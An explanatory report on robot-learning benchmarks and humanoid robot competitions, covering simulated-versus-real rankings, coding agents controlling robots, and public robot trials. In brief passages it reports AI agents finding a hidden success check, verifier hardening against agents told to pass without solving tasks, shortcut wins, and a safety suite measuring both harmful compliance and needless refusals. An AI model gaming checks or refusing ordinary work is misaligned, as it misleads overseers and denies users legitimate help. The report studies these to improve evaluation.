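| Colour of the light | 97% | 93% | 7% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Objects moved by up to 10 cm | 95% | 55% | 23% |
| Objects moved by up to 30 cm | 63% | 35% | 18% |
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

Of the three models, only π0.5 was really robust to lighting, although *RoboLab* concludes that the models were robust. The oldest, π0, succeeded in 70% of episodes in dim light but failed every time with moving shadows or overexposure. Small differences in the table mean little, because the researchers ran only about ten episodes in many settings.

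The effect of the wrist camera is much clearer. The researchers moved the cameras at random and trained a neural network to estimate which positions were most likely, given that the robot had succeeded. For the wrist camera, these positions fell within a narrow range around its normal position. The policies tolerated much larger changes to the external camera. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so a small tilt shifts the apparent position of everything the robot is about to grasp.

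RoboDojo's standard stations keep the cameras in fixed positions. This is sensible for comparing policies, but the results may leave out one of the most likely problems in a home, where somebody will eventually knock the camera.

π0.5 also did worse with vaguer instructions, completing 15.3% of RoboLab's 120 tasks compared with 28.0% with the usual instructions. Some runs passed despite mistakes. In one, the robot put an orange into the bin along with the objects it had been asked to move. RoboLab therefore separately counts events like grasping the wrong object.

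#### Choosing the next condition

Testing one change at a time misses failures caused by combinations of changes. A policy may cope with a higher table or a moved camera alone, but fail when both change. If each of the 22 kinds of change were either present or absent, there would be more than four million combinations, too many to test.

A tester can save trials by using a statistical model to choose the next condition. The model estimates the success rate under every combination of conditions, including untested ones, and the uncertainty of each estimate. The tester then runs the trial that should reduce the uncertainty most. For example, if a robot succeeds on tables 70 and 75 cm high and fails at 90 and 95 cm, a trial at 82 cm would help locate the height at which it starts to fail, while another trial at 70 cm would add very little information.

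This method works only if similar conditions usually give similar results. If a robot fails only when the table is exactly 73 cm high, because its elbow hits the edge, the model may never select that height for testing. The tester also can't report the raw share of successes as the robot's success rate, because the method picks conditions where the outcome is uncertain. Instead, the tester has to estimate the rate from the model, weighting each condition by how often it will occur in use. For a household robot, that requires data on the height of people's tables.

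### Do simulated and real rankings agree?

*RoboLab* compared its ranking of four policies with RoboArena's and found that the two were identical. The policies were π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and one based on PaliGemma. NVIDIA, which runs RoboLab, describes this on the leaderboard's website as strong agreement between the simulated benchmark and real robots. The match is unlikely to be luck, since four policies can be ordered in 24 ways and two unrelated rankings would match only about 4% of the time. But these policies were easy to separate. Their success rates in RoboLab were 28%, 15.5%, 5% and 3.4%, and most people who had used them could have guessed the order. The agreement does not show that RoboLab can correctly rank policies with similar success rates, such as 40% and 42%.

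RoboDojo is a harder test because it ran ten policies both in simulation and on real robots. The table shows their ranks by partial credit, with scores out of 100 in brackets.

| Policy | In simulation | On real robots |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1 (11.4) | 1 (22.9) |
| X-VLA | 2 (10.1) | 5 (7.6) |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 3 (6.9) | 4 (7.9) |
| StarVLA-α | 4 (6.4) | 8 (4.1) |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5 (5.8) | 3 (9.0) |
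| π0 | 6 (3.5) | 7 (5.8) |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 7 (2.9) | 6 (5.9) |
| InternVLA-A1 | 8 (2.5) | 2 (12.0) |
| DM0 | 9 (0.5) | 10 (0.0) |
| Spirit v1.5 | 10 (0.2) | 9 (1.6) |

*RoboDojo* describes the policies' rankings in simulation and on real robots as partly aligned. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, works out to 0.58. Much of that agreement comes from DM0 and Spirit v1.5, which failed at almost everything in both settings. Among the other eight policies, the correlation is only 0.19. The simulator correctly identified the best policy and the two worst, but its ranking of the seven in between was a poor guide to their order on real robots.

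This doesn't prove that the simulator is unrealistic, because the organisers did not try to match the simulated tasks to the real ones. InternVLA-A1 came second on real robots largely because of two tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles, which account for 11 of its 13 successes. With a different set of 18 tasks, it might have come sixth. Measuring the simulation-to-reality gap by itself would require running the same policies on the same tasks in both settings, with enough trials to distinguish the mid-ranked policies.

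Developers can still use a simulator to discard policies that hardly work, as most already do, but there is too little evidence to justify using one to choose between two good policies.

#### New entries on RoboLab

The question has become more pressing since RoboLab's paper, because scores have risen so much. π0.5 was the best policy in the paper, with 28.0%. On the later leaderboard it shares eleventh place, and AMP1 leads with 86.0% over 3,000 episodes. NVIDIA lists AMP1 as an agentic language model, meaning that a language model directs the robot. AMP1 completed 79% of the most complex tasks, compared with 13.5% for π0.5. RoboLab's tasks are simpler than many of RoboDojo's, but this is still a very large improvement in a short time.

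None of the four policies behind the agreement with RoboArena works this way. AMP1 also receives depth images, which record the distance to each point in the scene. Real depth cameras often measure glass and shiny metal poorly, so the performance of a system that relies on depth could drop more than π0.5's when it moves to a real robot. It might also drop less, if the language model detects its mistakes. A few hundred paired comparisons on DROID robots would help settle this.

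NVIDIA has paused submissions to the leaderboard while it revises the process. Until recently, its staff ran all the tests, which *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* described as good protection against cheating.

### One developer, two very different results

Spirit, a vision-language-action model from a Chinese company of the same name, appears to have the most inconsistent results across the leaderboards. It was competing for first place in RoboArena, according to the same essay. In RoboDojo, Spirit v1.5 completed 0.14% of its simulated trials and, on real robots, one trial out of 180, a bowl-stacking task.

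The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. The essay doesn't include a version number, so the two leaderboards may have tested different models. RoboArena also marked Spirit's position as uncertain because Spirit had been in so few comparisons, and an average policy can easily win most of its first few comparisons.

Bad luck, by contrast, cannot explain RoboDojo's low figure, because one success in 180 trials is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 3%. The different kinds of score don't explain the gap between the two results either. RoboArena ranks policies against one another, so a policy could come first there and still fail most of the time, but Spirit v1.5 also ranked ninth out of ten on real robots in RoboDojo.

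The tasks and the training differed more. RoboArena uses one arm, mostly to pick things up and put them somewhere else, whereas RoboDojo uses two arms that often have to work together. In RoboArena, developers enter a policy that is ready to use, and they can prepare it for the DROID robot however they think best. In RoboDojo, the organisers trained the published Spirit v1.5 further on 100 demonstrations of each task. For the real robots, they used the same number of training steps and examples per step as for π0.5. Spirit v1.5 therefore got no less training than π0.5, but settings that suit one model can make another perform badly.

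RoboDojo's result therefore applies to Spirit v1.5 after this training. A developer with two-armed robots, 100 demonstrations per task and little time to adjust the settings would have good reason to choose π0.5 instead. Spirit's own engineers could test whether the model itself is weak by training it on the same demonstrations and submitting it again. If it still completed only one trial in 180, the training settings would no longer plausibly explain the failures.

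## AI agents that write programs to control robots

RoboDojo's designers knew they would be testing learned policies. A coding agent, a language model with tools for writing and running programs, is less predictable. It can steer the robot directly by looking at an image, commanding a short movement and looking again. It can write a controller, a program that reads the sensors and moves the robot without further help from the model. It can also train a policy and let the policy control the robot.

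A fair test must therefore fix the starting scene, the goal and the resources, and let the agent choose its method. This freedom makes cheating easier, because an agent that can run any program may find files that no robot could see. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from the group Grid Robotics, mentions a study in which agents found a hidden success check within one session.

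### The Embodied First Exam

In *Embodied First Exam*, released in November 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested coding agents on 1,156 simulated tasks with 47 robots, from single arms to humanoids and flying robots. The team adapted 26 of the exam's 35 task suites from existing benchmarks, including BEHAVIOR, RoboDojo and RoboLab, and built the other nine to cover tasks such as untying knots, assembling IKEA furniture and playing badminton.

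The agent works in a sealed-off workspace and can't access the verifier, a separate program that determines whether the attempt succeeded. The verifier uses only what happened in the simulated world, so an agent can't pass by saying it has finished. Before adding a suite of tasks, the team told an agent to pass the tasks without solving them, and fixed the verifier if the agent succeeded.

A task can come in up to three settings, with the same starting scene, success rule and time limit:

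| | Privileged | Standard | Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | The exact state of everything in the simulator | The robot's cameras and joint sensors | The robot's cameras and joint sensors |
| Resets | Unlimited | None, except in nine suites that allow 3 to 50 | As in Standard |
| While the agent thinks | The agent controls the simulator's clock | The world pauses | The world keeps moving |
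| What counts | A replay of the movements the agent hands in | The live attempt | The live attempt |

An agent with full access could edit an object's position instead of using the robot to move it, so the verifier replays only the robot's movements in a fresh copy of the scene, where such an edit has no effect.

In a sample of 1,489 attempts, agents steered the robot directly in 61% of Standard attempts, but wrote programs to control it in 82% of Privileged attempts and 97% of Realtime ones. A language model that takes seconds to answer is too slow to return a badminton shot, so GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that tracked the shuttlecock with two cameras and swung the racket. It revised the program whenever play paused, and won 11–4.

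### A tomato in a closed fridge

Wang and colleagues divide tasks into stages, each a change in the world. To put a tomato into a closed fridge, a robot must open the door, place the tomato on a shelf and shut the door. The door is shut at the start, so the robot has to undo that condition and later restore it.

In the exam, this is part of a longer, six-stage BEHAVIOR task. A two-armed robot must carry a tomato and a carton of milk from a car to the fridge, and also open a garage door and close the car. GPT-6 Astra completed all six stages in the Privileged setting. In the Standard setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 opened both doors and put the tomato in the fridge, then fell while carrying the milk. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped the tomato and never touched the fridge, so the only condition still met was that the fridge was closed.

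The verifier marked both Standard attempts as failures, although Claude Opus 5.5 got much further. To record such differences, Wang and colleagues assigned each failed attempt at most one failure stage. If something irreversible happened, such as a fall, the failure stage is the one in which it happened. Otherwise, it is the stage of the earliest mistake that the agent never corrected.

### How many tasks the agents solved

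The team tested eight agents on a core set of 456 tasks, with one attempt per test. The four best in the Standard setting were:

| Model | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391 tests) | Realtime (54 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |

These figures understate how well the agents would do on the whole exam, because the team removed tasks it considered easy and those that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved in a screening run. Luna belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, so the screening may have removed tasks that suit Astra. If so, Astra's lead would be larger on an unscreened set. The highest possible score is also unclear, because 392 of the 1,156 tasks have no reference solution to prove that a robot can do them.

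Together, the three strongest agents solved 48% of the Standard tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 64 tests that GPT-6 Astra failed, which might suggest that the models have different strengths, though some of this must be luck because each agent had only one attempt per test. GPT-6 Astra cost about $27 per Standard attempt, roughly four times as much as either rival. Its cost per solved test was around $81, compared with about $27 for Claude Opus 5.5.

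On the 54 tasks that have both a Standard and a Realtime test, GPT-6 Astra had 23 successes in the Standard tests and 17 in the Realtime tests, where the simulation does not pause for the model. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 15 to five. The Realtime tests are still easier for slow models than they would be at normal speed, because the team ran some demanding simulations at a fraction of that speed.

### What resets and exact positions added

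On the 391 tasks with both settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% with full access to the simulator (the Privileged setting) and 30% without it. To find out why, the team reran the model with two parts of the Privileged setting added to the ordinary interface: a query for the exact position and state of every object, and unlimited resets, including the ability to save a scene and return to it.

| What GPT-6 Astra had | All 391 tasks | Earlier failures at precise stages (91) | Earlier failures at coarse stages (97) |
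|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | 28% | – | – |
| Ordinary interface, with no signal of success | 31% | 19% | 14% |
| Exact state | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Unlimited resets | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Both | 68% | 47% | 67% |
| Privileged setting | 77% | 73% | 60% |

The ordinary interface scores 28% here, rather than the 30% above, because these runs used the Realtime version of 50 tasks. The last two columns show the share of earlier failures that the agent now solved. The agent would have solved some of these on any second attempt, and the run without a success signal gives a rough idea of how many.

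Resets helped more than exact state. Resets added 25 points alone and 23 on top of exact state, while exact state added 17 points alone and 15 on top of resets. Because these effects nearly add up, resets and exact state seem to solve mostly different problems. The remaining gap may come from other privileges, such as advancing the physics one step at a time.

Comparing the columns for precise and coarse stages suggests what those problems are. A precise stage needs a tight fit, an exact position or path, or contact with a moving object, while a coarse one might only require putting something in a box. Giving the agent exact state more than doubled the share of coarse failures it solved, compared with a second attempt, but hardly helped at precise stages. This is plausible, because an agent that knows where a key and a lock are still has to try the key to find out how it will shift in the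 gripper when it touches the lock.

When resets were allowed, two-thirds of the successes came in episodes that began from a saved scene. The agent could fail at a hard step, return to the moment before it and try something else. Agents that practised BEHAVIOR tasks in a simulator had the same advantage. A household robot can't undo dropping a glass jug, so the 77% result mostly shows that GPT-6 Astra can find a solution when it can undo its failures.

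Resets also mattered more than speed. On the 50 Realtime tests, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 64% with resets, and to 80% when it was also given the exact state, even though the world never paused. Given enough practice, the agent could usually write a program that was fast enough.

All of these results come from simulation. The only physical test was a buzz wire game, in which a robot arm guides a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. Each agent did eight trials in a row. Between the first four trials and the last four, GPT-6 Astra's average progress along the wire rose from 65% to 94%, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 35% to 62.5%. The agents may have improved with practice, but with only one series each, the rise could be due to chance. The game can't show how well the exam predicts performance on real robots.

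### Where attempts went wrong

Different agents tended to fail at the same stage of a task. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same Standard test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time, compared with the 31% expected if the stages were random. In one task, the robot must catch a ball in a cup, pour it into a slot and catch it again when it rebounds. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch but missed the second, some because the cup hit the ramp and others because the ball never left the cup. In another task, all three strongest agents put a battery in a wastebasket and then tipped the robot over on the way to the next one, much as robots fell between tasks in 2015.

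Failure rates also varied by type of stage. Agents failed at 66% of the stages that change a material, such as wiping, 45% of those that move the robot's body, and 20% of those that involve a mechanism such as a door. These rates are a poor guide to new tasks. When Wang and colleagues ranked pairs of more specific stage types by failure rate using all suites but one, the order held in the remaining suite only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

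Other models wrote these labels. GPT-6.1 Sol, a relative of GPT-6 Astra, wrote most of them from videos and logs, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them. Sol's relation to Astra could bias comparisons between agents, but not the success rates, which come from the verifier. The labels are much more reliable about where a failure occurred than why. For 47% of the failures, the recorded cause is just "control", and the labels often don't distinguish a wrong estimate of an object's position from a badly executed movement. Human post-mortems of the 2015 Finals had a similar weakness.

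### Why only trained policies won at soccer

In the soccer task, an agent controls two humanoid robots against two opponents. It has to command every joint, so it must make the robots walk before it can work on tactics. One version of the task provides a graphics processor (GPU), which makes training a neural network practical, and a reinforcement learning library, while the other version provides neither.

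In the Standard and Realtime settings, agents with the GPU trained a policy in 17 of 20 attempts and won four matches. Agents without it wrote the walking movements by hand in all 20 attempts and won none. In GPT-6 Astra's Standard match with the GPU, its trained robots covered 690 metres, about as far as their opponents, and won 10–8. In its Standard match without the GPU, its hand-programmed robots fell 59 times, covered less than half their opponents' distance and lost 3–13. Balance depends on many small corrections that are hard to write as rules, but a policy can learn them from millions of simulated steps.

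Four wins to none is weak evidence by itself, because if the GPU made no difference, all four wins would still occur in the GPU version about 5% of the time. The GPU version also included practice copies of the match and an example of how to train a walking policy, so it is unclear how many agents would have thought of training one unprompted. Agents trained a policy in only six of the 1,489 attempts in the whole sample.

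In the Privileged setting, agents won five matches, three of them without a GPU. Each winner took a shortcut by reusing the opponents' trained walking network, which came with the simulator.

### Hazardous requests

The exam's safety suite has 72 tasks, 50 of them in the core set. It pairs requests that would cause harm if carried out literally with harmless requests of the same kind, so an agent that always refuses or always obeys will fail half the tasks. Some hazards are hidden or appear only during the task.

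An earlier benchmark, *SafeAgentBench* (2024), covered hazards in 750 simulated tasks, but the model wrote a high-level plan and a separate controller carried it out. In the exam, the agent moves the robot itself and the verifier judges the physical outcome. This matters because a model's refusals in conversation are a poor guide to whether it will refuse when controlling a robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites tests in which six models refused 72% of harmful requests in text but only 18% when they controlled a real robot.

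The eight agents failed at least 314 of their roughly 400 attempts at the core safety tasks. GPT-6 Astra led in overall success, but it failed 13 tests in this suite that Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon passed, more than in any other suite, so it was not the safest choice for every request.

Labellers classified about a quarter of the failures as breaking a task's rule. They used this label only when nothing more specific, such as a collision, described the failure, so the true share of unsafe behaviour may be higher. In 13% of failures, the robot met every condition of the task at some point, and most of these attempts failed because it broke a rule. Many other failures were ordinary clumsiness, such as placing an object badly.

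The suite's success rate combines refusals, unnecessary refusals, safe completions and serious violations, so an agent that refuses to pour a glass of water and one that pours bleach into a drink would each fail one test. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends reporting the four separately, which would be much more useful to anyone deciding whether to use the robot in a kitchen.

### Agents as robot engineers

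Controlling a robot is only part of a roboticist's work. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can also train policies, build vision systems and design hardware. Its 51 simulated tasks fall into four areas. In most tasks, the agent has a few hours to develop a solution, which a verifier then tests under conditions the agent has not seen.

| Area | Example | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
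|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive control | Write tools that a different agent uses for a new kitchen task | 82 | 67 | 51 |
| Policy learning | Train a humanoid to copy a dance | 71 | 72 | 70 |
| Perception | Estimate a block's position while an arm partly hides it | 82 | 65 | 39 |
| Mechanical design | Design a wheeled base that fits three different arms | 58 | 53 | 54 |
| Overall index | Average of the four areas | 73.4 | 64.0 | 53.4 |

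Scores run from 0 to 100. The models scored close together in policy learning, which resembles ordinary machine-learning work, and far apart in perception. The index gives each area equal weight, although the areas contain very different numbers of tasks. Designing the wheeled base is a single task but makes up an eighth of the index, as much as 22 of the simplest kitchen tasks combined, so one lucky design could noticeably change a model's overall score.

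The policies that agents trained did well only under conditions the agents could practise. In tasks where agents could rehearse the final test, their success during development predicted the final score to within five points. When the verifier changed the conditions in ways hidden from the agents, scores fell by 19 points on one set of robot tasks and 41 on another. Several agents trained against disturbances they invented, but none eliminated the drop. Human developers have the same difficulty, as the 2015 teams found when the course differed slightly from their replicas.

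Most of the 11 models designed a structurally valid wheeled base, but every model's base scored zero for static stability when paired with the arm that suited it worst. The instructions listed stability as a requirement but did not describe the test.

Ma and colleagues also gave agents increasing amounts of help with five kitchen tasks, up to the exact positions of objects. Most models improved, but GPT-6 Astra gained little because it already did well with the basic interface. This seems to conflict with the Embodied First Exam, where giving the model exact state raised its success rate from 28% to 45%. The most likely explanation is that such help is most useful on tasks a model can't already do, and the kitchen tasks were easier. They included opening a fridge and closing a cabinet, and the agent had up to eight hours to practise in other kitchens.

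### A model or a whole system?

A language model can't move a robot by itself. It needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* criticizes evaluations for often not stating whether they measure the model or the complete system around it.

The Embodied First Exam shows that a model's rank can depend on the harness it is tested in. In Codex, OpenAI's own harness, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the Standard tests, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 29% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 26%. In Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra came last with 22%, while the other two solved 25% each. Part of the drop may come from the adapter that translates between one company's harness and another's model, so the result doesn't prove that Claude Code is a worse harness. Gemini 4 Argon solved 24% in Google's own harness, less than in either of the other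 two, perhaps because Google's harness ends the session whenever a content filter blocks a reply.

The range is even wider when different groups choose their own conditions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects these results for GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo's simulated tasks:

| Reported success | What the model had |
|---|---|
| 22.5% | A written recipe for each task and direct control of the arms |
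| 37.8% | The same recipes, experience from practice scenes and more time to reason |
| 46.9% | A library of tools built on the benchmark's own tasks |
| 69.9% | A few general tools and no task-specific help |
| 81.9% | Demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps |
| 85.0% | The general tools and about a page of guidance per task |

All six systems scored higher than the 8.8% of the best learned policy in RoboDojo's original test, so the advantage of this approach is probably real. But the label "GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo" doesn't identify which of these systems a report describes. The step limit alone can decide the result. When one group recounted another system's successes under RoboDojo's normal limit, the score fell from 47.1% to 1.0% because 97 of the 99 successes had come after that limit.

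A developer choosing between models should test them with the same harness, tools and limits. A customer buying a finished robot cares about the whole system and has no reason to restrict it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes publishing a "harness card" with every result to show which kind of test produced the score. The card would list the model and harness versions, the tools, everything the agent could observe, whether the world paused while the agent was thinking, and how often a person stepped in.

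## From public demonstration to daily operation

Few customers will ever read a harness card. They usually first see a robot in a video, where the maker decides what to show. Once they own the robot, it has to work every day without the maker's staff present. Getting from a demonstration to daily operation can take many years. Almost thirteen years passed between the Urban Challenge, where six driverless cars finished a course in staged traffic, and the first driverless taxi service open to the general public.

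### How a true video can mislead

A video can be genuine in every frame and still give viewers the wrong idea. The simplest way is to film several attempts and publish the best one. If a robot succeeds one time in five, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

so a company with a poor robot and a free afternoon will probably get its video. The video also does little to separate good robots from bad ones. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten would almost certainly produce a success in ten takes, but that makes it only 1.1 times as likely to produce one as the poor robot. If the company had promised to film a single attempt and publish whatever happened, a success would be 4.5 times as likely from the better robot.

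Cuts make a bigger difference. Suppose the company wants to show five chores in a row, and the robot completes each one time in five. The chance of five successes in one uncut take is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so ten takes would almost certainly all fail. If the company films each chore separately, with up to ten takes each, its chance of getting all five is 57%. An uncut sequence is therefore much better evidence, since a robot needs a success rate of about 58% per chore to have an even chance of one flawless sequence in ten takes.

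A manufacturer can also rehearse a demonstration. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, with a caption claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Hyunjoo Jin's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (2023) reports a senior Tesla engineer's sworn testimony that the car followed a route the team had mapped in three dimensions beforehand, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that one car hit a fence while trying to park. The car in the video did drive the route, but viewers could not tell how well it would drive on other routes.

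Remote control is even harder to see, because a teleoperated arm and an autonomous one can make the same movements. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid folding a shirt, then said in a follow-up post that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. Speeding up a video can also hide how slow a robot is. The policies in *RoboEval* took three to ten times as long as people, so a clip at five times normal speed could make one of them look as quick as a person. Some makers print the playback speed in a corner of the picture, where viewers can check it.

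A live demonstration prevents the maker from showing only the best take. At the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Galbot played tennis against the former professional Zheng Jie in an online broadcast. It fell over during play and got up again, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). An edited film could have left out the fall. But the robot had trained specifically for tennis through millions of simulated rounds, so the match still showed a practised skill.

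### The World Humanoid Robot Games

The games took place in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026, with some of the work events held the week before. Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) counts 666 teams and 2,056 robots in 51 events, up from 280 teams and 26 events in 2025. The robots were less varied than these totals suggest. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which makes the Tiangong robots, and its partners organised more than 60 teams with nearly 200 robots, according to 北京青年报's *“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026). Tiangong robots took the first four places in the long jump.

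#### Records on a flat track

The robots improved enormously in a year.

| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Human world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
| High jump | 0.96 m (standing) | 3.40 m (standing) | 2.45 m (with a run-up) |

These are official results from races in which nobody could steer the robots, so they are far better evidence than a video. But finishing times don't reflect what happens after the finish line. AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) reports that the sprinters were bad at braking and slammed into a thick mat a few metres past the line. Photographs in Reuters' *Faster, stronger, (occasionally) upright* (2026) show one robot in flames after a 100-metre heat and staff carrying another away on a stretcher.

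The track was also very predictable. The Tiangong robots followed the painted lane lines in 2025 but located themselves on a map in 2026, which let them run faster, according to 新京报's *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026). The smaller Tiangong Omni won its 400-metre class in 45.66 seconds, including a time penalty. The next day, its team won the 400-metre obstacle race in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, as Zhang and Chen (2026) reported in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*. With obstacles, the same distance took more than five times as long, even though the obstacle races were the only track events that allowed remote control.

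Adding other robots had a similar effect. Four sprints at the record pace would take less than 35 seconds, but the winning time in the 4 × 100 metre relay was 2 minutes 20.79 seconds, according to 新华网's *2026世界人形机器人运动会赛况* (2026). The robots had to hand over a baton on a track only 2.1 metres wide, where large machines on preset paths could easily collide. Only one team completed the race and reached the final.

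#### What half marks for remote control did

In the twenty-one events that imitated jobs, autonomous robots kept their full score and remote-controlled robots kept half. In the household event, a single human intervention made the whole run count as remote-controlled (Tao, 2026, *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*).

If a robot has earned 200 points by itself and gets stuck with 100 still available, it keeps the 200 if its team leaves it alone. If somebody helps and the robot then earns every remaining point, its total of 300 is halved to 150. Helping raises the final score only if the robot goes on to more than double its points. Teams therefore had no reason to give a little help near the end, which made autonomous scores unusually easy to interpret. A family would want the opposite incentive, since a minute of remote help is much better than a load of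 wet laundry left on the floor.

Under this rule, a perfect remote-controlled run earned 150 of 300 points, so an autonomous robot needed only half the points to match it. Most teams still chose remote control, according to 北青网's *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用* (2026). Presumably they doubted that their robots could earn half the points autonomously, or did not want to take the risk.

#### Restaurants, cables and a real fire station

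| Event | What the robot had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Tidy a living room, fold clothes, do the laundry, and break off to take in a parcel | Galbot won autonomously with 305 points |
| Restaurant | Move model buns with tongs, heat them in a microwave and deliver a drink | Galbot won autonomously in 6 minutes 55 seconds |
| Shop | Pick an order, restock shelves and return misplaced goods | Galbot took all three medals |
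| Power tools | Drive as many screws as possible in five minutes | The winner drove 18 autonomously |
| Cable connection | Connect eight USB plugs in five minutes | No autonomous robot won |
| Firefighting | Identify hazardous materials, close three valves and put out a fire | 3 of the 12 teams that competed on the reported day finished |

Galbot's results are the strongest evidence from the games that a robot can do a long series of chores by itself. In the shop event, nobody reset the robot between jobs, and the organisers chose the empty shelf positions at random, so a fixed sequence of movements would have failed. After the household event, teams had up to five chances to repeat the skills they had shown, and Galbot passed on its first. These details come from 北青网, whose article reads like publicity for Galbot. The article's figure of 305 points is higher than the 300 points in Tao's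 account, so the organisers must have awarded extra points, perhaps for the parcel.

The restaurant task was more constrained than it looked. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the robots had to set the microwave to five minutes and lost points if they were more than one minute off. The food was plastic, so a robot could not overcook it. In *“硅基帮手”迈出走向生活的第一步* (杨, 2026), organising committee member Gong Xiao said that autonomous robots had done better than many people expected. But they could still go wrong after slight changes in an object's material, softness or angle.

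Small imperfections of this kind may explain the cable event. Each plug had a right and a wrong way up, and each connection earned one point, according to 央视网's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会线缆连接预赛完赛 14支队伍进入决赛* (2026). A remote-controlled robot could therefore score at most four points. *灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (夏, 2026) lists the four hand events that autonomous robots won, and cable connection is not among them. If the final used the preliminary round's scoring, no autonomous robot can have connected more than four plugs in five minutes, even though one ran faster than any human sprinter ever has that same week.

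Hammering nails was difficult for a similar reason. A referee explained in 央视新闻's *钉钉固定、拆箱拆包……机器人从“能走能跳”迈向“能干细活”* (2026) that the first blow has to be straight, and that many nails went in at an angle and did not count.

Practice on the exact task made a large difference. One student team used a remote-controlled arm to move 33 beans with tweezers in the preliminary round. After changing its grip and adjusting its software, it moved 71 in the final a week later. Another team entered nearly every hand event without training specifically for any of them, and its robot moved three beans in the preliminary round, according to 北京日报's *八大难题考验机器人指尖功夫* (2026). The teams differed in much more than practice, but a customer who hopes to give a robot new tasks every day should care more about the second team's result.

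Firefighting came closest to working conditions, because the organisers held it at a real fire station, outdoors and in the rain. *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026) reports that rain and changing light made it harder for the robots to recognise things. The Tiangong team, whose robots won the 100 metres, completed one of the three tasks. A robot from UniX AI finished but needed two attempts to aim the extinguisher. Its team had allowed up to three attempts and programmed the robot to look for white smoke after each one, so that it would not spray a fire it had already put out.

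A Beijing official, Liu Weiliang, told Xinhua that performance at the games was "evidence of commercial viability". Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher whom Zhang and Chen interviewed, disagreed, arguing that a fast 100 metres does not show that a robot can work in a factory for eight hours. The researcher has the better argument, because the longest work events lasted only about 30 minutes and an eight-hour shift is as long as sixteen of them. A robot with a 90% chance of getting through each half hour without a failure would have only a 19% chance of getting through the whole shift without one.

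### A park, an underpass and a library

The German study that put a litter robot in front of a Munich museum tested each of its robots twice, first under controlled conditions and then in public. Memmesheimer and colleagues used three commercially available robots: Pepper, a talking robot that recommends books; the litter collector, made by Angsa; and a floor sweeper made by Adlatus. Between 2023 and 2025, they held a planning workshop in Bonn and two test days for each robot.

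A panel of specialists assessed the robots in four categories. Task fulfilment covered whether the robot completed its work and how fast. Interaction quality covered whether people could understand the robot and feel comfortable around it. Safety experts tested emergency stops, obstacle detection and the force of collisions. Each project had to produce a business plan for the economic viability category.

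| Robot | Controlled test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper, library | 35.7% of the points for a conversation | 43.2% |
| Angsa, park | Missed mostly unfamiliar litter, such as rubber bands | Collected 16 of 23 items on a lawn and 15 of 15 on gravel |
| Adlatus, underpass | Removed 10 of 10 coffee spills and 9 of 10 pieces of paper | Removed paper, broken glass and smaller cups, but spread the coffee around |

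Pepper's percentages were better in public, but each comes from a single conversation, and the one in the library went badly for the visitor. The network was unstable, the room was noisy, and the robot often misunderstood commands or got stuck processing them. It found information about the book the visitor wanted but could not say where the book was, because the team had not connected it to the library's catalogue, which hardly matters in a laboratory.

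The sweeper's figures are misleading in a similar way. Its cleaning rate rose from 13.5 square metres a minute in a closed-off part of the underpass to 14.5 in the later test, even though it was now smearing coffee across the floor. In the park, the robot steered around people, as it should, and so missed the litter near them. Its suction also could not lift bottle caps that had sunk into the grass. The first test would not have shown this problem, because the caps lay on the surface of a synthetic lawn.

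The robot's own records were an even worse guide. For one 41-minute run, the panel put out 23 items, but the robot's internal log listed 219 as collected. Most of the difference was litter that was already in the park, but the software had also counted rotten leaves as cigarette butts. An operator relying on the log would have thought the robot was doing very well, and could not have learned from it what the robot had missed.

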